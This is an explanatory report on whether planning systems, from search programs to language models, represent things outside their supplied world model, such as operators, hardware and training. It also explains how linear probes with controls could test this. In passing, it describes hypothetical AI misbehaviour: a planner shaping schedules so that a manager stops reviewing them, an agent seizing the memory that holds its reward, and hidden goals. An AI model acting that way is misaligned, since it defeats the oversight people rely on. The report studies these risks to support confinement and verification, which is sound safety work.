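# Probing a planner's internal representations for entities outside its supplied world model

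## What is a planner with a supplied world model, and what lies outside that model?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner takes a description of a domain and a goal, and returns either a sequence of actions to reach the goal or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The description is the planner's supplied world model. Engineers usually write it in a formal language, and in the classical setting the planner works only from that. For example, the world model of a program that solves chess problems includes the board and the rules, but not the room around the board.

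Some AI safety researchers hope to turn this narrowness into a safety property. A very capable planner that reasons only about what its supplied world model contains would have no representation of the people who run it or of its own hardware, and so no basis for deliberate plans about them. In this report, confinement means this property, and an outside entity is anything real that the model leaves out. Confinement is hard to check because many planners are now neural networks, whose contents nobody wrote by hand, so finding out what one represents means looking inside it.

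### A planner for a small warehouse

The standard notation for world models is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain it with the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. A domain file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the available actions. A second file lists the particular truck, package and cities, the starting state and the goal. One plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

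A warehouse works just as well, and companies already use planners there. Picture a floor divided into square cells, with two robots, four shelves and a packing station. Orders come in: bring shelf 3 to the station, then shelf 1. The planner has to schedule the robots so that every order gets its shelf and nothing collides. (Real research problems can be this small. *CREST* (2026), on rearranging warehouse shelves, works through a case with exactly two robots and four shelves.)

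Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the usual formal definition. A planning task has five components, ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, and for the warehouse they look like this:

- S is the set of states. One state fixes the cell of every robot and shelf, which robot is carrying what, and which orders are still open.
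- A is the set of actions. At each tick the planner gives every robot one instruction: move to a neighbouring cell, lift, put down or wait.
- γ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action to the next state. It has no value for some pairs, and in those cases the action is not applicable. A robot can't lift a shelf that isn't there, and two robots can't enter the same cell or swap cells.
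- s₀ is the starting state.
- G is the set of goal states, here every state with no open orders.

A plan is executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in G. A short program can check both.

Researchers can add detail to the model without changing its basic character, and they can prove results about it. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) describes each robot by four numbers (two coordinates, a heading and a speed) and makes turning take time. *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) proves that its planner delivers every order in any finite sequence, given explicit assumptions about where robots can wait and how they find paths. That theorem applies to the model, which leaves out much of what a real warehouse contains.

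### What the model leaves out

Four kinds of entities lie outside the warehouse planner's world model: the people who read its plans, the computer it runs on, the process that trained and scored it, and the physical warehouse that the grid represents.

The shift manager, who reads the schedule and approves it or sends it back, is not in S. The customers waiting for their parcels are also outside entities, because S represents an order only as a shelf number with a status.

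The computer is mostly absent too, but some planners keep track of their own running time. These planners find a rough schedule quickly and improve it until time runs out. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution*, gave one of them 60 seconds per problem. A program that stops itself at such a limit has to check a clock, so it holds a number about its own running that the warehouse model lacks. Under a strict definition, this already breaks confinement, so the definition will catch harmless things like this along with the worrying ones.

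A learned planner, unlike a hand-written search program, has a training process. A script computed a score, perhaps orders delivered per simulated hour, and a training procedure adjusted the network to raise it. The script, the score and the machine that stored them are real, but they lie outside a world model that contains only robots, shelves and orders.

The standard grid model ignores turning, acceleration and delays. When Yan and colleagues ran schedules in a physics simulator, robots finished schedules from planners that modelled turning in 27–33% less time than schedules from the standard model, and adding speed and acceleration to the model cut the time by another 17–20%. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a working demonstration fleet whose central server sends out actions and receives reports of completion,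 but has no information about where each robot is. If a robot's bumper hits something, the robot pauses for five seconds and carries on. At most, the server receives a late report.

Which entities count as outside depends on the model. If the warehouse model includes human pickers, they are inside it, while the manager who reads the schedule is still outside. The model supplied to a planner that allocates jobs in a data centre already includes computers, so finding a representation of a computer in that planner would not show that it represents anything outside its model. A probe would need to test whether the planner represents the particular computer it runs on.

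### Three kinds of planner

Whether a planner represents entities outside its supplied world model is a different question for a search program, a network trained only on the formal model, and a general language model.

A search program explores possible states one after another. It stores variables that a programmer defined, including any stopwatch, and anyone with the source code can list them without a probe. A test by Corrêa and colleagues shows how little else the program contains. They replaced every name in their PDDL files with a random string, so that "truck" became gibberish. This makes no difference to a search program, which uses names only as labels.

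Now suppose the company trains a neural network only on millions of simulated shifts. The network receives the grid as numbers and returns moves. It never receives text, photographs or records of the real world, so it might represent nothing beyond robots, shelves and orders. But we can no longer check this by reading the source code, because what the network has learned is stored in its weights. A well-known similar case is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on moves from the board game Othello, though it predicts moves and does little that could be called planning.

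A general language model, by contrast, learned from an enormous body of human writing, so it has knowledge of managers, computers, machine learning and warehouses before it receives a PDDL file. The useful question is therefore whether that knowledge is active while the model plans, not whether it exists.

There is some evidence that language models still bring outside knowledge to planning when the names in their supplied world model are scrambled. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks with the original names, against 234 for the best of three classical planners, and 231 with scrambled names. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell further, from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, which suggests that the models had relied partly on the meanings of the words. Gemini's written reasoning gave more direct evidence of outside knowledge. It often recognised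 a scrambled version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from structure alone. It did the same for three other domains, including a transport problem similar to the warehouse example, but never for the remaining four. Recognising a puzzle is far from representing the person who set it, and reasoning text is not the same as internal activity.

A language model can also break the rules in its supplied world model, unlike a correctly written search program. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described tasks to language-model agents in ordinary prose and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. Most of the failed runs ended when an agent took an action that violated the stated preconditions.

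### Why anyone wants confinement

The idea belongs to a larger set of proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the warehouse, the specification might forbid any robot from stopping in front of the fire exit, and the verifier would check each schedule against that rule before any robot moved.

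Such a proof covers only what the world model represents. For example, a schedule could keep the fire exit clear but also be laid out so that the manager, after a month of tidy printouts, stops reading them. The verifier would pass this schedule because the world model doesn't include the manager. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to cover every effect that matters for the specification, but that puts a heavy burden on whoever writes the model. Confinement would help by limiting the planner, since a planner with no representation of the manager can't choose a schedule for its effect on the manager.

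A similar argument applies to training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an AI that has learned to pursue reward. The theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward) assumes that the mechanism providing the reward lies outside the agent's environment. In practice the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that understood this could get more reward by taking control of that memory location than by doing its job. Working that out would take a good understanding of computing and machine learning, which a warehouse planner that represents only shelves and robots doesn't have.

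The definition of guaranteed safe AI nevertheless does not include confinement. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach is agnostic about how developers produced the AI and about any methods for containing it. The closest they come to confinement is an AI that would write proofs for the verifier. It would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only from mathematics and computer science. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world beyond those fields, which limits its potential for seeking power. This reasoning seems unjustified for two of the four kinds of outside entity, hardware and training procedures, because the computer science literature covers both extensively and a system that had read all of it would know a lot about them.

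davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier sketch by the same Dalrymple, goes further and makes the formal world model the only source of information for the central planning system. That is a restriction on inputs. It makes confinement more plausible without establishing what the trained system represents. The author has since marked the sketch as largely outdated, and the British programme that grew out of it, Safeguarded AI, has changed course as well. ARIA (2025), the public agency that funds the programme, announced that it would put its effort into mathematical tools instead of specialised AI systems to use them, because general models had improved faster than expected. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, confirmed that £18 million once meant for fine-tuning models had gone to those tools. If general models end up doing the planning,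 the hard case is the one with outside knowledge already in the weights.

### Looking inside a network

When a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that stands for some property, such as "robot 2 is carrying a shelf". Features are often directions, meaning that the further the activations point a certain way, the more strongly the property is present. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) states the linear representation hypothesis, which is that language models encode many high-level properties this way.

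A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from a network's activations. A researcher records the activations for thousands of warehouse states, labels each state according to whether robot 2 is carrying a shelf, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the sum also works on new states, the activations contain that information. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that probes test what information is present, and that a network can contain information it never uses. To check for use, researchers steer the network by adding the direction given by the probe's weights to the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probes to work on language between 2016 and 2019, which produced a large catalogue of what activations contain,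 and warns that drawing conclusions from such findings still requires care.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The method is attractive for confinement because it might reveal an outside entity that nobody had in mind, whereas a probe can detect only entities that somebody thought of and found examples for. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with probes on Othello-GPT, where the properties of interest are all on the board.

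Researchers who probe a planning network usually look for things its planning ought to involve. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) contains a checklist for finding planning inside a Sokoban-type game-playing agent. It covers only things inside the game, namely future moves several steps ahead, routes that run forward from boxes and backward from targets, and plans that the agent revises when a route is blocked. No published study appears to have probed a planner that learned only within a formal model for representations of its human operators, its hardware, its training or the physical world. The nearest evidence comes from game-playing networks, which researchers have probed for entities inside the game, and from language models, which contain plenty of outside knowledge and are not confined to a formal model.

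## How could the outside world get into the planner's representations?

Several researchers have proposed AI systems that would stay inside a supplied model, or at least remain ignorant of their own place in the world. Critics soon found flaws in these proposals, and each flaw points to a way for outside information to get in. The arguments are all theoretical, and nobody appears to have tested them on a working planner.

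### Proposals for a system that stays inside

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described the purest version of a planner confined to its supplied model in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*. Engineers write a very detailed model of a sealed room containing a person with cancer, a month's supplies and some programmable surgical tools. They define the AI's preferences only over what happens in that room. The AI sends commands to the modelled tools until the modelled patient has no cancer, and people then adapt the method to real patients. Armstrong expects the first attempts to kill the modelled patient through some gap in the definition of "alive and not having cancer", after which the engineers tighten the definition and try again. An AI with no preferences about anything beyond the room should have no motive to hide a trick in its output for the people who read it.

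One commenter replied that as long as reality has a causal influence on the model, the AI's motivation includes reality. The commenter gave the example of an AI that wants only to win an online shooting game. Its goal lies entirely inside the game, but it could win by finding out who the other players are and harassing them over the chat. In the cancer case, real people keep giving the modelled patient cancer, so an AI that understood this might try to stop them.

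Defenders of the idea answered that the engineers should reset the AI after each episode and give it a fixed model that it never revises, so that the room is just a very large mathematics problem, like factoring a big number. This answer works for a search program, which has one model and can't form another, but it is much weaker for a system that learns. Another commenter pointed out that such a system forms its own models of the room, so the designers would need a proof that none of them includes anything outside it. Armstrong's condition also doesn't guarantee confinement, because it limits what the AI wants. A planner could meet the condition and still contain a detailed picture of its operators.

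*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a restriction that would stop an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allow it only a crude model. This is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. It would probably end up building something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job, because that would improve its other predictions. Similarly, an AI mathematician that must never learn whether 333 is prime couldn't safely multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the result would show that 333 is divisible by 3.

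The warehouse planner could get around an exclusion in the same way. Suppose its designers forbid any model of the shift manager but score the planner on how many schedules the manager approves. It could learn a variable for "schedules like this get sent back", which would be in effect a model of the manager. Yudkowsky allows that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice. Confinement also looks easier than the basement case in one respect. A planner trained only on robots and shelves can't reason from facts about the rest of the world, so the only links that matter are those between the warehouse data and whatever produces them.

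In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a weaker restriction than confinement. The system would learn to predict all the data on the internet, so its world model would contain many outside entities, but it would not identify any of them as itself. For example, it might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico is running a new AI project without concluding "that is me".

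One of Byrnes's examples was a hypercomputer running Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable way of predicting the data and favours the shortest. Byrnes first wrote that the hypercomputer's world model would certainly not contain a statement that it was such a machine, but later corrected this in a footnote. The hypercomputer only selects a predictive algorithm, and whether that algorithm is self-unaware is much less obvious. The correction applies equally to a trained planner, because engineers write the training procedure, which then produces the network. A commenter argued that a system often predicts better if it represents itself as something that affects the world, and saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. Byrnes accepted much of the criticism and called the post brainstorming. If the commenter is right, the only way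 to find out is to examine the system after training.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, describes the most developed proposal, the Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to give probabilities for answers to questions. It is meant to learn about the whole world, so it isn't confined either. Its definition includes having "no built-in situational awareness", meaning no built-in knowledge of what it is or of the circumstances in which it is running.

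The qualifier "built-in" matters because Bengio and co-authors, who say flatly in another passage that the Scientist AI has no situational awareness, also describe how it could acquire some. A user could keep feeding it new observations along with its own earlier answers. A hidden agent inside it could also try to infer its situation from the bits of the question. Their remedies are to keep no memory between queries and to avoid mentioning the AI in the question. If the question has to mention the AI, it can stipulate that the AI is cut off from the world. This last remedy seems awkward, since describing the AI as cut off also reveals to it that there is an AI.

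### A means and a reason

Information about the manager might be available to a planner that has no use for it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes availability from use. It represents a decision problem as a graph, with arrows for causal influence and special nodes for the decision and for the utility, which is the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximise. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. This requires a path of arrows from the variable to the decision and an incentive to use the information that travels along it. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), describes these two requirements as "both a means, and a reason".

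The test has two steps. First, we delete the arrow into the decision from each of the decision-maker's observations that tells us nothing more about the utility once we know the decision and all the other observations. Then we check whether any path still runs from the variable of interest to the decision. If there is none, a response incentive is impossible.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, gender has no effect on grades, so an optimal predictor can ignore it even though it is an input. Race is not an input, but it affects which school a student attended, so the graph allows a response incentive on race through the school.

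The warehouse has both cases. If every problem file carries the server's serial number in its header, the planner could represent the server, but doing so wouldn't help it plan. The customers never appear in the file, but their habits shape the order list, and any good schedule depends on that list. A good planner therefore responds to customers in the technical sense. This doesn't mean it represents them, so a response incentive is weaker evidence of representation than the term suggests.

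The absence of an incentive is also weak evidence. It shows only that some optimal policy ignores the variable. Another optimal policy may respond to it, and training could find that one. However, Bengio and co-authors argue that useless contents should tend to disappear. In their scheme, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions make it 1,024 times less probable. In a network with limited capacity, any extra computation would also make predictions worse elsewhere. Their argument concerns hidden goals, but it also applies to unused knowledge. How strongly it applies to an ordinary network trained by reward is an open question.

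### Pretrained weights

The company could train a general language model further (fine-tune it) on warehouse schedules. If the score counts only deliveries, fine-tuning would reward the planner little for using the outside knowledge already in its weights, and not at all for erasing it.

Training from scratch would close this route. Bengio and co-authors choose it for their long-term plan, but mainly because a model pretrained on human text imitates people and may pick up human-like agency. In the short term, they would still fine-tune an existing model. They also suggest distilling narrow systems from a general one, so that each narrow system knows only the relevant fields of science. If a planner meant to be confined were built this way, someone would have to check that its knowledge was really that narrow, because its training data would come from a general system with a lot of outside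 knowledge. Training from scratch also means giving up the general skill that has made language models strong planners.

### Order logs

Suppose the company does train from scratch on several years of its own orders, keeping only the shelf numbers and times. Orders still stop at ten at night and dip at lunch. One picker is a little slower, so shelves come back late on that picker's days. A network trained on these logs could learn the working hours and something close to the staff rota. It would have a variable that tracks people's activity but no concept of people who eat and sleep.

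Removing names from real data often achieves less than people expect. A commenter on Byrnes's post had worked for a company that sold advertising insights. The company scrubbed its customer data for export from the EU and met the legal standard, but staff later found they could still narrow any customer down to about three people. They were probably trying to, whereas a network would match records like this only if doing so improved its score.

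The remedy is to generate training problems from the supplied model instead of taking them from logs. This works very well for board games. As Bengio and co-authors point out, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman with the help of games generated from those rules. A warehouse is harder, because someone has to decide how often each shelf gets an order. If the engineers copy the hourly rates from the real logs, the training problems will again contain the pattern of the working day. Uniformly random orders would remove that pattern, but the planner would then train for traffic it will never encounter.

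Once the planner is running in the real warehouse, its problems are real and can carry information about the outside world. Freezing the weights and starting fresh for every problem, as the Scientist AI does for every query, helps because the planner then can't accumulate information about the week. A single long order list might still be enough to show that it is evening.

### Scores and corrections

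A script that scores schedules by counting deliveries per simulated hour doesn't involve people, but many companies would also have someone, such as the manager, rate the schedules. The planner can then use the ratings to model the manager, which can improve its score. If the manager dislikes robots parked near the break room, a planner that predicts this will score better than one that doesn't.

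Human approval can also influence the planner without any ratings. If engineers train twenty networks and keep the one whose schedules look best to them, they have selected for looking good to engineers, even if none of the networks represents an engineer. Armstrong raises this problem for his own proposal. Repeated testing and correction is one of its main attractions, but too much of it turns the whole set-up into an optimisation process aimed at human approval, which he does not consider safe.

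Engineers could close the route only by fixing the objective in advance and computing it from the model alone. The Scientist AI is trained in roughly this way. Its objective is independent of real-world interactions, and training changes only the system's own parameters. In Dalrymple's open agency architecture, people would audit a formal specification instead of judging plans. Their reactions to simulated outcomes would be used only to find safety properties missing from the specification.

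That channel is much narrower, but each revision of the specification still carries a little information about whoever asked for it. Closing the channel completely seems unwise, because a company that never corrected its planner would keep every mistake in the first specification.

### Clocks and chips

Byrnes gives the example of a race condition, a bug in which a program's result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The timing depends on the physical machine, so information about the machine can leak into the world model. Such information can also leak in without a bug. Graphics chips often add long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the last digits of the total can depend on the order of the additions. And a planner that spends 60 seconds improving its schedule will complete fewer rounds of improvement on a busy server, so the number of rounds is a rough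 measure of the server's load.

Dalrymple proposes deterministic execution, in which the same input always leads to exactly the same computation, to prevent "input side-channels". Dalrymple also proposes formally verifying the whole computing environment before anyone trains a model large enough to pose a serious accident risk. The warehouse company could run the search for a fixed number of steps instead of 60 seconds and make its chips add in a fixed order, though this would probably make the planner somewhat slower.

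Determinism prevents the current state of the machine from influencing the planner, but information about the outside world can still arrive in the weights or in the problem itself. Byrnes at first listed any deterministic computation as an example of a self-unaware system, but withdrew the example after a commenter noted that ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which Byrnes had given as the standard example of self-awareness, can be deterministic too.

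Byrnes proposes flagging some variables as part of the world model and others as self-knowledge, and preventing the two from mixing, perhaps with a formal proof that they never do. Byrnes reasons that a system can connect its decisions with their effects only if it has both a record of its own workings, such as "I wrote 0 into register X", and information about what happened in the world as a result. Removing the information about effects from the data is very hard, so Byrnes would cut off the record of the system's workings instead, which turns the task into a problem of computer security.

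In a hand-written search program, it is quite practical to keep information about the outside world separate from the planning. The program's stopwatch is one variable, and a programmer can check that only the stopping rule reads it. A neural network has no labelled variables to keep apart, and any activation can combine information from any part of the input. Engineers can keep clock readings and memory use out of the input, but they can't use flags to control what the network infers from the rest.

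A planner would usually have no reason to use this kind of information, since rounding noise doesn't help it deliver a shelf. The time limit is an exception, because a planner that has to decide whether to begin another round of improvement does better if it represents how much time is left.

### What a capable planner has to model

Good planning might require a model of the wider world, in which case closing these routes would only produce a bad planner. Some recent theorems about idealised agents in mathematically defined environments are relevant here, and they hold for any architecture.

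Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They prove that, for almost all tasks of a certain type, the agent's optimal decisions across a large set of such changes are enough to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the utility, directly or through other variables. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

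In the simulated warehouse, a blocked aisle is a causal ancestor of the score, but the manager isn't. If approvals count towards the score, the manager's preferences become ancestors too, and a planner would have to model them to keep performing well when the manager changes. Strictly, the theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't alter the environment that determines the utility, and moving robots does alter it. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.

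Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their environment. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps, they prove, must have learned the environment's transition function, here in a version with probabilities. The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose that a robot's lift works 90% of the time, and that orders keep arriving so that any state can come round again. The questioner gives the planner an either-or goal: have the robot attempt 100 lifts, having committed at the outset either to "at most *k* will work" or to "more than *k* will work". A competent planner picks the likelier option. As the questioner raises *k* from 0 to 100, the choice flips at around 90, and this reveals the probability. The error in the estimate satisfies

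|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate, n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.045. The bound does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without having learned anything about the transition probabilities.

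This theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the estimate is less accurate when the agent randomises. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and shows that an agent with a partial view needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what it can't see.

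Another of Nayebi's results, relevant to the order logs, is that good performance on tasks from a mixture of regimes favours an internal state that tracks the current regime. If the best moves differ between the day and night shifts and the order list doesn't identify the shift, a good planner will tend to track it, even if its supplied world model doesn't include shifts. The logs would then give the planner both a reason to track the shift and the information to do so.

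All of these results concern distinctions that matter for the agent's goals. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. So none of them implies that a planner scored on simulated deliveries must represent its manager, server or training script. This is encouraging for confinement, because competence inside a model doesn't by itself require knowledge of what lies outside it.

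However, the relevant environment is whatever determines the score, and that may be larger than the model the engineers wrote down. If a bug in the scoring script gives full marks to any schedule too long for the server's memory, the memory limit affects the score, and the theorems no longer give a reason to expect the planner to ignore it. The theorems also set only a minimum on what a planner represents. It may represent far more than its task requires, as a fine-tuned language model surely does. The method that Richens and colleagues use to extract a world model could miss this surplus, because it uses only the agent's choices. They acknowledge that it can underestimate what an agent has learned, and that probing the activations may succeed where it fails.

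## How is a probe for an outside entity built, and what do probes find inside planners?

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the planner trained on the company's order logs represents when the slow picker is on duty. The only sign of this in the planner's input is that shelves come back late. This is a convenient first case because the picker on duty changes from day to day. The server and the training script are much harder to probe for because they don't change.

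### Building the probe

The engineer first labels each planning problem 1 if it comes from a day when the slow picker was at the packing station, and 0 otherwise. The engineer then collects pairs of problems that differ in the label and in as little else as possible, such as two order lists of the same length from the same hour on different days. If the slow picker mostly works evenings and the engineer forgets to match the hour, the probe will detect evenings instead of the picker.

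The engineer then runs the planner on every problem and saves the activations at each layer. In a language model, each layer has one vector per token (a word or part of a word), so the engineer has to choose which tokens to read. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 to write plans for PDDL domains and used probes to test whether the model distinguished valid actions from invalid ones. They stopped each plan at a random step, appended every possible next action in turn, and averaged the activations over that action's tokens.

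The simplest probe is a difference of means. Call the activations at one layer h, their average over the problems with label 1 μ₁, and their average over the others μ₀. The probe's direction and its score for a new problem are

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖  and  s(h) = d · h

The double bars stand for the length of the vector, so d always has length one. Logistic regression instead looks for the weights w and the constant b that make

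P(label = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

fit the labels best. If the property has several values, such as the contents of a square on a board, each value gets its own weights and the probe picks the value with the highest sum.

Logistic regression can discount activations that are noisy or that duplicate each other, but it overfits more easily. With 512 activations and 500 training examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the 1s from the 0s perfectly, even if the engineer assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The probe's score is therefore informative only on new problems.

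That score is usually the AUROC. With 100 new problems of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs containing one of each, and if the probe gives the higher score to the right one in 8,200 of them, the AUROC is 0.82. Many planning studies instead report F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. F1 is useful when one class is much more common than the other. In the study by Emami and colleagues, invalid actions often made up over 90% of the examples. A probe that always answered "invalid" would then be right over 90% of the time, but its F1 would be zero because it would never identify a valid action.

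The engineer also has to choose a layer, and needs separate data to do so. Suppose there are 32 layers and only 50 test problems of each kind. The AUROC of a worthless probe then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 32 independent worthless probes would reach about 0.62 by luck. To avoid this, the engineer can use one set of problems for training, another for choosing the layer and a third for the reported score. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which probes language models for hidden parts of a game such as an opponent's private cards, uses a three-way split of this kind. In the warehouse, all the problems from one day should go into the same set, because otherwise the probe could do well by recognising the day.

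### Ruling out false positives

A good score on new problems can mislead, because the two groups may differ in some obvious way that almost any reading of the activations would pick up. One check that takes little compute is to score a few hundred random directions on the same problems. If late shelves shift most of the activations a little, many random directions will also separate the groups to some extent, and the probe has to do clearly better than them.

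A probe may also have learned the task by itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on labels that the network is unlikely to represent. In their work on language, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. They call the difference between the probes' scores on the real and control tasks selectivity. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than more flexible probes with similar accuracy.

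*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is a memorised list. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that fit planning better. Its probes predict which states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which shows how well a probe can read position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

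For the picker, the control uses weekday instead of position. If the slow picker works most Tuesdays, the engineer can shuffle the labels among the Tuesdays and see whether the real probe still does better than one trained on the shuffled labels. If the picker works every Tuesday and no other day, no control will help, because the picker's workdays and the Tuesdays are the same days.

The third check uses an untrained network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had run very many tests without correcting for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for probes. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could partly tell positive from negative using the activations of a language model with random weights. This happens because a random layer transforms its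 input without destroying the information in it, and the probe can recover some of that information. The paper proposes repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. For probing, this removes some false discoveries and makes many other effects much smaller.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million human chess games and probed them for player skill. The probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger trained network and 69.3% of the time on the same network with random weights. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would have credited it with a lot of information that was easy to read off the moves.

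These baselines can also hide a real leak. In the earlier example, where the problem files had the server's serial number in the header, a probe for the server would score 1.0 on the trained planner, on a randomised copy and on the raw input. The planner's advantage over its baselines would be zero, even though it could be using the serial number. For an outside entity, the engineer should therefore report the raw score as well as the advantage. A high raw score with no advantage is a reason to clean up the input.

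### Facts that never vary

None of this works for "I run on this server" if the company has only one server and the input never mentions it. The statement is true for every problem, so every label is 1. Without any 0s, there is no μ₀ to subtract and the AUROC is undefined. Logistic regression can fit the labels as closely as anyone likes with w = 0 and a large b.

More problems of the same kind don't help. Suppose the network does represent its server, and that this adds the same vector c to the activations every time:

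h(x) = g(x) + c

Here x is the problem and g(x) is everything that depends on it. A probe learns from differences between problems, and

h(x) − h(x′) = g(x) − g(x′)

so c cancels. The engineer can compute the average activations, but this gives the average of g plus c, with no way to tell how much belongs to each. The fact might not appear in the activations at all. Training could have produced weights that suit a server with that much memory, without any activation that stands for the server.

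A fact can vary without ever reaching the planner. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents whose simulator lacks some features of the real world, so that many real states look like the same simulator state. If the problem file is the same whether or not the manager is on holiday, a deterministic planner computes the same activations in both cases, and no probe can beat 0.5. This is a valid negative result about this input. A constant fact gives no score at all, so it should not be reported as 0.5.

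With a language model, the engineer can write "you are running on server A" in some prompts and "server B" in others, then probe for the difference. But this probe would find how the model represents a sentence it has just read. To learn whether the model represents its server when nobody has mentioned one, the engineer would have to apply the probe to ordinary prompts and decide what score counts as "no". The engineer can't write such sentences into the input of a planner that receives only a grid of numbers.

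Another option is to vary the fact during training, as roboticists already do for other reasons. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of running robots, the simulator's physical parameters change at random, and a "student" policy has to infer them from its recent history to match a "teacher" that receives them directly. The company could likewise train its planner on servers with different memory limits and let the limit affect which schedules succeed. The engineer could then probe for the limit. However, this training makes it both possible and useful for the planner to represent its server, which may not have been true for the original planner. A positive result would therefore be weak evidence about the original, though it would be a good test of the probing method.

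Alternatively, the engineer could train ten planners, five on server A and five on server B, and run them all on the same problems. Each network can then be labelled by its server, but neurons in the same position can play different roles in separately trained networks. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change a network's behaviour, but a probe trained on another network would read the wrong activations. Starting every run from the same partly trained network reduces this problem. The engineer could also compare a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, such as the distance between the activations for two problems.

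The sample also has only ten independent examples, one per network, however many problems the networks solve. In 512 dimensions, a weighted sum can split ten points into almost any two groups. A better test would compare the true assignment of server labels with every possible reassignment. With five networks per server there are 252 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 252. With three per server, it is only 1 in 20. Ten training runs are feasible for a small warehouse network but not for a large language model.

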